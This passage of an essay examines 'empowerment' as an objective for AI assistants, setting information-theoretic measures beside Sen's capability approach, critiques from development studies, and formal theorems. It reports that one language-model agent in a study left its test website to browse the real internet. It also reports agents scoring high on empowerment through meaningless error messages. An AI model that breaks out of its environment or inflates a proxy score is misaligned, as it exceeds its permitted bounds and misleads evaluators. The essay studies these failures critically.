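Kreps's formula gives the option of hopping a small value. Suppose walking home is worth 1 and hopping 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that she sprains an ankle, in which case walking is worth nothing and hopping on the other leg is still worth 0.2. Being able only to walk is worth 0.990, and being able to choose between walking and hopping is worth 0.992. The difference of 0.002 supports the people who want to keep the option open, but it is tiny because she will rarely need to hop.

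The formula agrees with counting only when we know almost nothing about what the person will want. Suppose the value of each option tomorrow is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ options is then worth $k/(k+1)$ on average, as in Turner and colleagues' simplest examples, so larger sets rank higher. Foster similarly notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of this approach can reduce to counting if all possible preferences are equally likely. This is the strongest justification for using empowerment in an assistant that does not guess people's goals, because it ranks sets as a helper would if they meant well but knew nothing about the person's preferences. But people's tastes are more predictable than that, since even a stranger knows that Sen is more likely to want to walk than hop.

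Empowerment and the expected value of the best option can rank sets of options in the same order but still differ in how much value they assign to an extra option. Each doubling of the number of options adds one bit of empowerment, whether it is from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024. On the random-value assumption, going from 1 option to 2 raises the expected value of the best option from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by about 0.001.

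The difference affects decisions under risk. Suppose an assistant can either secure 16 options for someone or take a gamble that leaves her with 1,024 options or only one, each with probability 1/2. The gamble gives an average of five bits of empowerment and the safe choice gives four, so an assistant that maximises expected empowerment gambles. If the options' values are random, the gamble is worth 0.75 on average and the safe choice 0.94, so she would be better off with the 16. The argument from unknown tastes justifies keeping some options open, but it does not justify risking a person's last few options for a chance at hundreds more.

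### Freedom apart from any particular option

The political philosopher Ian Carter defended the idea of an overall quantity of freedom on different grounds. He distinguished the value of being free to do particular things from the value of having freedom as such, which he called its non-specific value. Someone may value a right to travel because she wants to see Rome, but she may also value being free without having a particular use in mind. This is partly because nobody can predict which freedoms will be useful, and partly because freedom is part of living one's own life. Carter argued that if freedom has this kind of value, we need to be able to ask how much of it a person has before deciding which of her options are good.

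A defender of counting can therefore reply to Sen that the man who may only hop and the man who may only walk could have equal amounts of freedom, with the walker having a more valuable kind. Sen himself insisted in 1987 that the extent of a person's freedom and its importance to her well-being are separate questions. If we build the goodness of options into the measure, we can no longer ask whether freedom is good for people apart from the good options that come with it.

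Carter's argument seems right about the concept of freedom, but it offers limited support for empowerment as an objective. It shows that the amount of freedom matters, but not that nothing else does. An assistant has to choose which options to protect, so it also needs to know what they are worth. Carter's view also requires measuring total freedom, and the total depends on how we divide up actions. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, for example, proposed dividing the number of actions a person is free to take by the number on a complete list. If she is free to take three of four listed actions, the result is 75%, but if the list splits the forbidden action into three, the result falls to 50% even though her situation hasn't changed.

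### What people have reason to value

Sen's alternative starts from the kind of life a person can lead. In *Freedom of Choice*, he pointed out that many major famines happened when food was relatively plentiful. Landless labourers, herders and fishermen starved because they could no longer earn or trade for enough of it. They were not free to eat, even though there was food in the shops and nobody interfered with their legal rights.

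Sen uses "functionings" for the things that people can be or do, such as being well nourished, moving about freely and avoiding preventable illness. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings open to her. The capability approach judges her situation by her real freedom to achieve ways of living that she values and has reason to value. Because she must have reason to value them, an eighth brand of tomatoes does not count, even if it differs from the seventh, and being able to hop home adds little to her capability. Heitzig and Potham's individual power is a formal measure derived from this approach, but it omits the test of what people have reason to value.

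Sen has declined to fix a single list of the functionings that count, because he thinks the people concerned should decide through public discussion and because different purposes call for different lists. Anyone who wants to apply the capability approach therefore still has to work out which functionings count, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* includes under-theorisation among the main criticisms of the approach.

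The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, play, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. In her view, a just society brings everyone up to a minimum level of each, and more of one cannot make up for too little of another. Under empowerment, a gain in any kind of option can offset a loss in any other. The prisoner's ten bits from the radio could compensate for the loss of almost any single freedom, whereas on Nussbaum's list music cannot make up for confinement. Critics ask what authority a philosopher has to draw up such a list for everyone else.

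Ingrid Robeyns, another philosopher who works on the capability approach, proposed a procedure for choosing capabilities instead of a universal list of them. Under her procedure, researchers state their list and explain how they arrived at it. They start with the capabilities that ideally belong on the list, then cut it to those they can measure, so that readers can see which ones were dropped for lack of data. This gives people something definite to dispute, though it does not guarantee a good list.

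Heitzig and Potham cite Robeyns on how hard such lists are to compile, and they want an assistant to estimate people's power without having to understand deeply what different freedoms mean to them. Empowerment also avoids a written list, but someone still chooses what the model of the world records. If it records which song is playing but not whether the listener is in pain, relief from pain has no value in the calculation unless it also changes something the model records. A designer can make that choice without meaning to take a position on what matters in life, and the people it affects may never learn about it.

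## The case that people can feel empowered while power stays where it was

Sen and his critics disagree about which options matter. Social scientists who study empowerment programmes ask who decides what the options are, and whether that changes when people feel more in control. Structural power is the power to set other people's options through rules, ownership or official positions. A tenant who learns to deal confidently with her landlord may get repairs done sooner, but the landlord still sets the rent.

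The community psychologist Douglas Perkins (2010), in a handbook chapter also titled *Empowerment*, traces social scientists' use of the word to Barbara Solomon's 1976 book on social work in Black communities. Julian Rappaport then made it a central idea of community psychology, which studies people in their neighbourhoods and organisations. He objected that professionals treated people in distress as passive children, and he wanted those people to help design and control the services they used. The word soon spread to management, education and politics, where both conservatives and liberals adopted it.

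### Feeling in control and having control

In *What's wrong with empowerment* (1993), Stephanie Riger argued that community psychology confused a sense of empowerment with actual power. Researchers often measure empowerment by questionnaire, asking respondents, for example, whether people like them have plenty of ways to influence the government. A programme can raise scores on these questionnaires without giving anyone more money, votes or authority.

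Riger also objected that the field valued individual control more than community. In Perkins's summary of her argument, emphasising autonomy increases competition within and between groups and overshadows more cooperative approaches. Suppose two tenants' associations learn to lobby for the same repair budget. Members of both may become more confident and skilful, but if the budget stays the same, one association can get more only if the other gets less.

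Perkins agrees that far too much research has been about making people feel empowered, and too little about helping them gain the power to improve their material conditions. One of his examples is a rural development project in Puerto Rico, described by Irma Serrano-García in 1984. The organisers helped residents develop new skills and political ideas, but she concluded that their empowerment was an illusion, because the dominant institutions had not changed and the values of the wider culture still influenced the residents heavily. This is a demanding standard, since no village project could have changed the island's institutions. But her study shows that people can gain skills and political awareness while the institutions above them stay the same.

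Perkins describes a similar disappointment with the community health coalitions that spread across the United States from the late 1980s. Their supporters hoped to empower communities and improve public health, but careful evaluations were rare, and hardly any found clear success at either. He attributes this partly to the coalitions' dependence on foundations and government agencies, which may support public participation only as long as nobody questions their main policies.

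People can also make material gains while feeling more empowered. Susan Saegert and Gary Winkel studied low-income residents, mostly women from ethnic minorities, in New York housing co-operatives. The residents who took part gained in well-being, and the condition of their buildings improved. Co-operative members jointly control their building, so these residents had authority over repairs as well as confidence in dealing with them.

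Critics of workplace schemes argue that empowerment can even strengthen those who already hold power. Collins (1997) argued in *Two cheers for empowerment* that such schemes gave employees few rights and might really be a way to control them, and that the successful ones might repress key groups in the workplace. For example, a team that can organise its own work but cannot refuse its production target might police its members more closely than a manager would.

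### Succeeding within the rules or changing them

In 1997 the sociologist Tom Inglis distinguished empowerment from emancipation. He defined empowerment as developing the capacity to succeed within existing structures of power, and emancipation as analysing, resisting and challenging those structures. By these definitions, a class that teaches unemployed people to write better job applications empowers them, while one that helps them campaign against unfair hiring rules is closer to emancipation. Archibald and Wilson (2011) use the distinction in *Rethinking Empowerment* to criticise adult education, and complain that discussions of empowerment often leave out power altogether.

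What they leave out depends on what power is. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of it in 1974, which a dispute over factory pay can illustrate:

- **Winning open conflicts.** The workers ask for a rise, the owner refuses, and the owner gets his way.
- **Keeping issues off the agenda.** The owner lets a workers' committee discuss the canteen and the rota, but never pay.
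- **Shaping what people want.** The workers come to believe that pay is none of their business, so they never think of asking.

A questionnaire about control could be most misleading when the owner has shaped what the workers want. Those workers might report more control than workers who have just lost an open argument, because they never try anything the owner would block.

In *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999), the economist Naila Kabeer builds a similar concern into her definition of empowerment, which is the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Strategic choices, such as where to live, whether and whom to marry, and whether to have children, frame the smaller choices of everyday life. On this definition, someone who has always had plenty of choice may be powerful but has not been empowered.

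Kabeer (2005), in *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, adds that alternatives must both exist and be seen to exist. Kabeer regards it as a denial of choice when a woman accepts her husband's violence because she cannot imagine doing otherwise, even though she may appear to have chosen.

She then separates three parts of empowerment. Resources are the means of acting, and the terms on which a woman gets them matter as much as the amount. Money she can get only as a dependent member of her family may do little to help her make strategic choices. Agency is the process of making choices and acting on them. Achievements are the results of those choices, and the same achievement can have different meanings. For example, a paid job is better evidence of empowerment if a woman took it to become more independent than if poverty left her no alternative.

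Kabeer also distinguishes agency that makes women more effective in their existing roles from agency that changes those roles. In India, overall child mortality has fallen as more women have learned to read, which suggests that literacy makes them more effective as mothers. A smaller gap between the death rates of girls and boys would suggest that women were also acting against the belief that daughters are worth less than sons.

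This distinction makes counts of decisions hard to interpret. Kabeer cites a study from rural Bangladesh in which women without education took part in an average of 1.1 decisions, compared with 2.3 for women with secondary education. The difference is evidence that education can change power relations. But the averages don't show whether the extra decisions were strategic, and Kabeer warns that schooling can also train girls to accept a subordinate role.

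### Why a sense of control still matters

Marc Zimmerman, a leading theorist of psychological empowerment, had conceded an important part of this critique before Riger published hers. In *Taking Aim on Empowerment Research* (Zimmerman, 1990), he wrote that an empowered person "may have no real power in the political sense". But he defines psychological empowerment to include, as well as confidence, an understanding of what choices are available, who makes the important decisions and what influences those decisions.

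His example is a group of residents who want to stop toxic dumping. A petition signed by registered voters might work best on an elected official, while a protest march through an executive's neighbourhood might work better on the company. Residents who understand this have a better chance of stopping the dumping than residents who only feel confident.

A sense of control can also lead people to act. Zimmerman cites a study by David Chavis and Abraham Wandersman that followed members of neighbourhood associations over time. The results suggest that taking part increases people's sense of personal power, and that this sense makes them more likely to take part. If people never try to influence a decision because they expect to fail, a programme that changes their expectations removes a real obstacle.

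But Chavis and Wandersman also found that people could develop a sense of control without seeing any change in their group's power. Zimmerman concluded that an organisation that empowers its members may not have any influence itself, and that a programme may have to pursue the two aims separately. His defence therefore supports the view that felt agency is one cause of power, but it doesn't show that measuring felt agency can replace checking whether anyone has gained power.

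Many of the critics would accept this. Kabeer thinks empowerment often begins with how people see themselves. Perkins replies to Riger that every social movement raises hopes of power, and that even a group with solidarity still has to deal with groups that have more resources. He recommends starting with small projects because they are less likely to disappoint.

### Whether the critique reaches the formula

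These critics were writing about programmes for people, and no author appears to have raised their objection against AI empowerment in particular, so applying it to the formula is an inference. The formula seems at first to avoid the objection, because it does not measure feelings. A suggestion box that nobody reads gives employees zero bits of empowerment over company policy, however much they enjoy using it.

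The original definition has a weakness, because it measures a person's influence over what their sensors will detect. If the hotel adds a small screen to the guest's unconnected thermostat dial, showing the temperature she has chosen from 15 to 30 degrees, she controls which of 16 numbers she sees. She now has four bits of empowerment over the screen, although the room is as cold as before. An employer could do the same with the suggestion box by sending a different automatic reply to each kind of comment.

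A modeller can avoid this by measuring control over the room's temperature or the company's policy instead of control over what the person sees. Many later versions of empowerment take this approach. But the modeller has to know which effects are only for show, and an assistant that sees only text on a screen may be unable to check what happens off the screen.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can also miss power that shapes what people want. If an employer persuades workers never to want higher pay, their measured capability of getting it need not fall, because Heitzig and Potham calculate how the workers would fare if they did want it. An advantage of this method is that it does not count contentment as power.

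Effective empowerment has a related limitation. If no worker ever asks for a rise, the possibility of asking adds nothing to their scores. This is true whether they are satisfied with their pay, afraid of the owner or unable to imagine asking, and Kabeer wants to tell these cases apart.

### Sixteen shift patterns or a say over pay

An invented example shows how the formula can score choice within the rules higher than control over them. An assistant can secure one of two arrangements for a worker. Under the first, she chooses among 16 shift patterns but has no say over pay. Under the second, she chooses between only two shift patterns but also makes a binding choice between two pay rules. Every choice is certain to take effect.

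| Arrangement | Shift patterns | Pay rules she can choose | Possible outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible shifts | 16 | 1 | 16 | 4 bits |
| Say over pay | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 bits |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment over this one decision would secure the flexible shifts. Individual power gives the same result if each combination of shift and pay counts as one goal. The worker might agree, particularly if she has young children. But the calculation does not take into account that the employer sets her pay under one arrangement and she sets it under the other. If the designer had left the choice of pay rule off the list of possible actions, the second arrangement would score only one bit.

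A defender of empowerment can reply that a longer horizon and a richer description of the world would correct this. Suppose the better pay rule would let the worker save enough in five years to choose among eight new paths, such as retraining or moving to another city, while the old rule would leave her with only one. Under the flexible arrangement, she can still reach 16 outcomes. With a say over pay, she can reach 18 outcomes, or 4.17 bits, because two are available under the old rule and 16 under the better one. This reverses the ranking, but the two arrangements would tie if there were seven paths instead of eight.

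This reply works in principle, but the model's state must include her pay, her savings and what they make possible, and her actions must include choosing the pay rule. The model must also predict how her employer and the labour market will behave for five years. Choosing among 16 shifts once a month over that period alone gives about 10⁷² possible sequences, so the score would have to be approximated, and the approximation might miss slow institutional effects.

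As with the visit to a dying father, the calculation still gives no weight to anything that matters about a say over pay, such as its fairness, beyond the options it leads to.

Attempts to change the rules are also less certain to succeed than choices within them. Suppose the worker with 16 shift patterns gains the right to petition for higher pay, and a petition succeeds one time in ten. That right adds 0.055 bits to her empowerment, whereas a seventeenth shift pattern would add 0.087. The gap is much wider under Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, with their suggested exponent of 2. If each shift pattern is a goal, adding higher pay as a goal with a 10% chance of success increases her power by less than 0.001 bits, while a seventeenth shift pattern still adds 0.087.

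An assistant guided by either measure would therefore tend to prefer small, reliable conveniences to a slim chance of changing who makes the decisions, unless success would create many later options. This is a serious bias because campaigns against established power often begin with poor odds.

### What ten people can do together

Perkins considers empowerment collective by definition, and Kabeer argues that changes in individual women will do little by themselves to undermine an unequal system. Most formal measures instead start with one person and treat other people as part of her surroundings. Her score then depends on what the model predicts others will do.

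Suppose ten workers can win higher pay by walking out together. The table compares each worker's empowerment over whether pay rises with that of all ten treated as a single agent.

| Situation | Each worker | All ten as one agent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must walk out, but the others will stay | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All ten must walk out, and the other nine certainly will | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Nine must walk out, and the other nine certainly will | 0 bits | 1 bit |

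In the first row, no worker can change the outcome alone, so the individual scores add up to zero even though the group could win. In the second, each worker's decision determines whether the walkout succeeds. Their scores add up to ten bits, although the walkout can only succeed or fail. In the last row, the walkout will succeed whatever any one worker does, so each score drops to zero even though the group is stronger.

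An assistant that added up people's individual empowerment scores would have a reason to help the workers organise. But it would prefer a strike that any one person could break to one that could survive a defection.

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective for whole populations, but it still combines individual scores. If the two goals are higher pay and unchanged pay, each worker can attain only unchanged pay in the first row and only higher pay in the last. The measure weights both goals equally, so each worker's power score is the same in both rows, even though the strike has changed what the workers get.

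We could instead apply the formula to the group, because a channel can take the combined actions of ten people as its input. But we would have to decide which groups to include, and ten people can form 1,023 groups, counting each person alone as a group of one. A score that treats a group as one agent also would not show who makes the group's decisions. For example, Perkins describes a Nicaraguan agricultural co-operative that met its community's material needs and encouraged broad participation, but its leaders tended to be autocratic and its members were afraid to speak in meetings.

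### Who gives the power and who can take it back

Jennifer Gore (1990), in *What Can We Do for You!*, an essay on teaching, pointed out that the word "empower" often implies that an agent empowers others and that power is property to hand over. She thought some writers on education made teachers seem almost omnipotent and ignored the institutions that constrained them.

An assistant that opens options for a person fits this pattern, because the company that runs the assistant may be able to close them again. The empowerment score reflects this only if the model assigns some probability to the company closing them within the horizon. If the model predicts that the company will leave the options open, the score is the same as if the person controlled them herself. She still depends on the company's goodwill, much as the woman in Kabeer's account depends on her family for access to money.

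Research on people's use of AI can also take such arrangements as given. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, defines situational empowerment by whether people understand their circumstances and act on their own values, which they can do within any situation's constraints. The researchers chose this focus partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. Their definition covers manipulation of what people value, which the formal measures can overlook. But a worker who understands that she has no say over her pay and chooses the shift that best fits her values would count as empowered, even though she would still lack emancipation in Inglis's sense.

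## Whether more measured control means more goals reached

In the invented choice between 16 shift patterns and a say over pay, the arrangement with more empowerment might give a worker less of what matters to her. Defenders of empowerment can answer with a theorem guaranteeing that, under certain conditions, people whose actions carry more information into the future also get at least some of what they want. A later result puts empowerment and individual power at opposite ends of a chain of inequalities and shows how a person can have a lot of empowerment and reach none of her goals.

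### The guarantee for effective empowerment

The first theorem comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, and it concerns effective empowerment:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma(\pi_H)$$

The left side is the square root of the person's effective empowerment. On the right, $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward she obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the reward functions she might have. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions in the Boltzmann model of fallible choice, and $e$ is about 2.718. The theorem measures information in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If $\beta$ is 2 and her effective empowerment is 0.25, her average reward must be at least 0.5 × 2.718 / 2, or about 0.68.

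The theorem needs four conditions:

1. Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among all the states of the world is equally likely. Myers and colleagues call this skill coverage. It means that the person is as likely to care about any one state as about any other.
2. There is some way for the person and the assistant to behave that gives every state a positive probability of occurring. This is ergodicity.
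3. The person follows the Boltzmann model, and she judges her actions by what they would really lead to, given how the assistant behaves.
4. The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the horizon is long. The theorem does not specify how close.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, where a person ends up depends on her goals and hardly at all on any single action, so an action carries information about the distant future only to the extent that it reveals her reward function. Second, her actions reveal her reward function only if some of them bring her more reward than others, since otherwise she would choose among them at random. So if her actions carry information about the distant future, she must be getting more reward by choosing well than she would by choosing at random.

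The theorem connects control to reward, but only by setting a minimum, and the actual reward can fall while that minimum rises. With $\beta$ at 2, an assistant that raises effective empowerment from 0.09 to 0.16 lifts the guaranteed reward from 0.41 to 0.54, but the actual reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The guarantee also weakens as people choose better. If $\beta$ is 10, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees a reward of only 0.14, because someone who notices small differences in reward will vary her actions even when little is at stake. And because $\mathcal{J}$ is an average over possible rewards, a person with an unusual aim may get nothing.

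The theorem is meant to support methods that do not meet its fourth condition. The experiments in the same paper used a $\gamma$ of 0.9, and Empower, the coding assistant, corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.

The first condition matters most in what follows. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions of reward if the objective includes a correction that favours the states people are more likely to care about. But to calculate that correction, a designer would have to know what people tend to want.

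### Evidence from language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used the theorem as the starting point for evaluating AI agents. If it holds roughly in practice, agents with more effective empowerment should earn more reward on average across many goals, and a researcher could compare agents without writing a test for each goal. They estimated effective empowerment from text records of language models at work, using a version of Myers and colleagues' contrastive method. Their version first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state.

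They began with two games where they could also calculate the true values, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between rods. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the true values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They then varied the model, the length of its memory and whether they told it to reason step by step. Effective empowerment and reward rose and fell together. Without the instruction to reason, effective empowerment on the grid dropped from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

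In both games, the researchers picked the goals at random from the available positions, so skill coverage roughly held by design. The next tests used tasks written to resemble things people want done. In WebArena, agents carry out tasks on copies of websites, and in τ-bench, they use software tools to handle customer-service requests.

| Tasks | Models compared | Effective empowerment and reward |
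|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | 4 | Rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 |
| WebArena: shopping | 4 | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | 3 | Same order |
| τ-bench: retail | 3 | Reversed |

With the results pooled, the rank correlation between measured empowerment and reward was 0.39 in WebArena and 0.71 in τ-bench. Empowerment was a better guide to reward than the variety of states an agent visited, which had a correlation of −0.71 with reward in τ-bench because the weaker models did a greater variety of useless things. But three models will fall into the right order by luck one time in six, so the airline result is weak evidence by itself.

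The exceptions are more informative than the averages. In the retail tasks, where no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, the smaller models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages. Their actions determined which message appeared, so they scored high on effective empowerment while achieving almost nothing. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its empowerment score without helping it finish the tasks. In the shopping tasks, agents could navigate the site well enough, but Song and colleagues suspect they had trouble reasoning about prices.

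Measured control did track progress when the task depended on having control. In a version of the shop-administration site where the agent had to find and enter login details, estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be.) A valid login opens the rest of the site, which the agent needs to do the work.

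These comparisons involve agents of differing ability in the same surroundings. A more able agent will both steer and score better, so the two measures can correlate without one causing the other. An assistant, by contrast, changes the surroundings of one person whose ability stays the same. The study does not test whether choosing surroundings that raise her effective empowerment also raises her success.

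### Four quantities in order

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do compare surroundings. They consider a person pursuing one of $N$ possible goals for a fixed number of steps, and a robot that isn't given the goal. They place a new quantity, goal revelation, between individual power and empowerment. It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happened. With four equally likely goals, goal revelation is two bits if the observer can always identify the goal and zero if the observer can only guess.

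Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows from $s$, and $A$ is her sequence of actions. The second term is goal revelation. The third is the information that her actual behaviour carries into the future, which is effective empowerment measured over the whole period. The last is empowerment. On the far left is a floor, calculated from individual power $I_h$. It is zero if $I_h$ is zero or less, and otherwise

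$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - p\log_2(N-1),\qquad p = 1-\frac{2^{I_h}}{N}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $p$. The higher her individual power, the higher the floor.

The first inequality holds because an observer can guess her goal by looking at which one she attained. If she usually attains the goal she pursues, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the rate of right guesses into a minimum number of bits. This step assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no sequence of events attains two of them, and that none is attained at the start. A large number of bits does not imply that she usually attains her goal, since an observer may be able to identify the goal from the way she fails to reach it.

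Goal revelation cannot exceed the information in a person's behaviour, because her goal affects the world only through what she does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure that information only from her actions to later states. Ordinary mutual information would also count some of her reactions to what she sees as influence. However, her behaviour can carry far more information than her goal accounts for if she acts at random or for reasons unrelated to that goal.

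The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including her actual one. The gap can be large, because if she pursues one of $N$ goals without randomness, she uses at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however high her empowerment is.

All four quantities can be equal. In the earlier example with two buttons, one press in ten leads to the wrong room. If the person's goal is equally likely to be either room, then empowerment, the information in her behaviour, goal revelation and the floor are all 0.53 bits. The floor's value assumes an exponent of $\zeta = 1$ in the formula for individual power. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the same buttons give a floor of only 0.30 bits.

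### Seven switches and four rooms

In a small example, measured control and goals reached diverge as far as possible. A person stands in a hallway with four rooms, and her goal is to be in one of them. The hallway also has a panel of seven switches that have no bearing on any of her goals. At each of three steps, she can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and let the switches work.

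| What the robot frees | Possible sequences of events | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With the panel free, each of the three steps has eight distinguishable results (seven flips or no change), which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences. With the doors unlocked, she can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps or stay in the hallway throughout, which gives 13. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore lock her in the hallway with the switches.

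The ranking stays the same if, as in the original definition of empowerment, we count only the state after the third step instead of whole sequences. The panel can then show 64 patterns, which gives 6 bits, while the doors give 2.32. A longer horizon was the best defence of empowerment in the case of the prisoner's key, but here ten steps would still give 30 bits for the switches and 5.36 for the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches always score higher if there are at least $N+1$ of them, and that the lead grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

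Effective empowerment escapes the problem only if the person ignores the panel. If she wants a room and keeps trying its locked door, she changes nothing, so her behaviour carries no information, and a robot that maximised effective empowerment would unlock the doors. But the reward theorem assumes the Boltzmann model, in which people choose evenly among equally good actions. When the doors are locked, all 12 of her actions are equally useless. If she picks among them at random, her behaviour carries 7.9 bits over the three steps, more than the doors could give her, while goal revelation is still zero.

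In that case the reward theorem's inequality fails, because her effective empowerment is above zero but her reward is zero. The example breaks the skill coverage condition. If every state were equally likely to matter to her, she would be as likely to want a particular pattern of switches as a particular room, and control of the panel would be worth having. Ergodicity holds, at least from the starting point, because a robot that freed the panel and then the doors would let her reach every combination of pattern and room.

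The example is artificial, but the retail agents were in much the same position, since they had reliable influence over error messages that nobody wanted.

### Two buttons the wrong way round

The other counterexample keeps the person's influence the same but changes the results it gets her. Suppose there are two possible goals, each with its own button, and each button works 90% of the time. Otherwise, the same failure occurs whichever button she presses. An observer can identify her goal when the button works and learns nothing about it when the button fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

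Now someone swaps the wires, so that each button delivers the other outcome. The observer, who knows about the swap, can still tell which goal she was pursuing, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But her chance of success falls from 90% to zero. The floor also falls, from 0.53 bits to zero, because it depends on whether she attains her goal. Empowerment and effective empowerment do not change, and neither would any other measure that ignores whether outcomes match goals.

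One objection is that she would notice the swap and start pressing the other button. The example holds her behaviour fixed, which is realistic for a choice she makes once or whose results she never sees, but much less realistic for a light switch. The reward theorem also rules out the swap, because its third condition requires her to know what her actions lead to. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues found a simpler version of the problem in 2022, when they noticed that scrambling the keys of a control device does not change the information that its user's commands carry. They added a term that favours interfaces to which people give consistent commands, assuming that a confusing device makes commands noisier. Individual power can detect the swap without that assumption, but it needs an accurate model of which button she would press.

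### When every outcome counts as a goal

Neither failure can occur if every outcome is one of the person's possible goals and she knows what her actions do. Heitzig and Potham had already proved that when a fully rational person makes a single choice and might want any of the possible outcomes, her individual power is at least as great as her empowerment if $\zeta = 1$. If an action tends to produce some outcome, a rational person who wants that outcome will take the action, so whatever influence she has also improves her chances of getting what she wants. With the two buttons that lead to the wrong room one time in ten, her individual power is 0.85 bits and her empowerment is 0.53 bits.

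This is consistent with the chain, in which empowerment is the largest term, because the chain contains the floor and not individual power itself. However, individual power can be smaller than empowerment when $\zeta$ exceeds 1, as Heitzig and Potham's own reliability axiom requires. If both buttons lead to either room at random, empowerment is zero, but individual power with $\zeta = 2$ is −1 bit. For such exponents, the theorem compares individual power with empowerment minus a penalty for the uncertainty that remains once we know the person's action.

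The result also fails for people who make mistakes. For the fallible chooser from the menu example, given 50 options, individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is 2.71 bits, while empowerment is 5.64 bits. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that a similar relationship holds for sequences of choices but have not proved it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran a simulation to see how closely the measures agree under these favourable conditions. They generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions that lead to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and she always takes the action most likely to produce the one she wants. The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

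| Measures compared | Pick the same best state | Agree on which of two states is better |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 57.8% of worlds | About 88% of pairs |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 41.8% of worlds | About 81% of pairs |
| Empowerment and the floor | Not reported | About 79% of pairs |

(The last column converts the paper's rank correlations into shares of pairs.) Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, which understates it, because a random pick from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96% of the others for goal revelation.

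The floor ranks states in the same order as individual power. The last row therefore shows that empowerment and individual power rank roughly one pair of states in five differently, even when there is nothing irrelevant to control and no outcomes are swapped. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable stand-in for goal attainment in these worlds, but an assistant using it would still regularly make the second-best choice.

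### What the chain leaves open

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only individual power offers a positive guarantee about what people can achieve. This is true partly by definition, since individual power is the only one of the measures that includes whether they achieve anything. The more useful finding is that the other measures offer no such guarantee, however high their values.

The proofs cover one person with one goal at a time, in a world fully visible to her, the robot and the observer. The floor also applies to the robot's model of her, so it guarantees little about the real person if the model is poor. Heitzig is an author of both this paper and the rival measure that performs best in it, and the paper does not explore how a system could game that measure. An AI model, Claude, drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code under one author's direction. Other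 AI instances checked the work, and the authors take full responsibility for it. None of this makes the counterexamples wrong, and readers can check the sums for the switches and buttons by hand, but the choice of which failures to present deserves some independent scrutiny.

They also propose a way to monitor systems in use that allows goals to overlap. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would by chance. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and a typical session satisfies two of the ten. The chance rate is then 20%, and goal revelation must be at least 1.2 bits. But if people never attained their goal in sessions that satisfied two others, the formula would still give a minimum of 0.32 bits. The success rate alone is a better warning sign. Calculating it also requires knowing what each person was trying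 to do, so this method is no longer goal-agnostic.

Every quantity in the chain except empowerment depends on the list of goals, and so does the conclusion about the switches. A defender of empowerment could leave the panel out of the description of the world, and empowerment would then be higher with the doors unlocked. A critic could also add goals to the list. If every pattern on the panel counts as a goal alongside the four rooms, individual power is 6 bits with the switches free and 2.32 bits with the doors unlocked, so a robot that maximised individual power would lock the doors too.

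## Who loses control when an assistant empowers one person

The robot that locked its user in a hallway harmed nobody else, because she was alone in the building, but most assistants will work among people they do not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose a colleague could choose among eight free slots before the manager got the assistant, and between two afterwards. Her empowerment over the time of her meeting has fallen from three bits to one, although nobody told the assistant to limit her choices.

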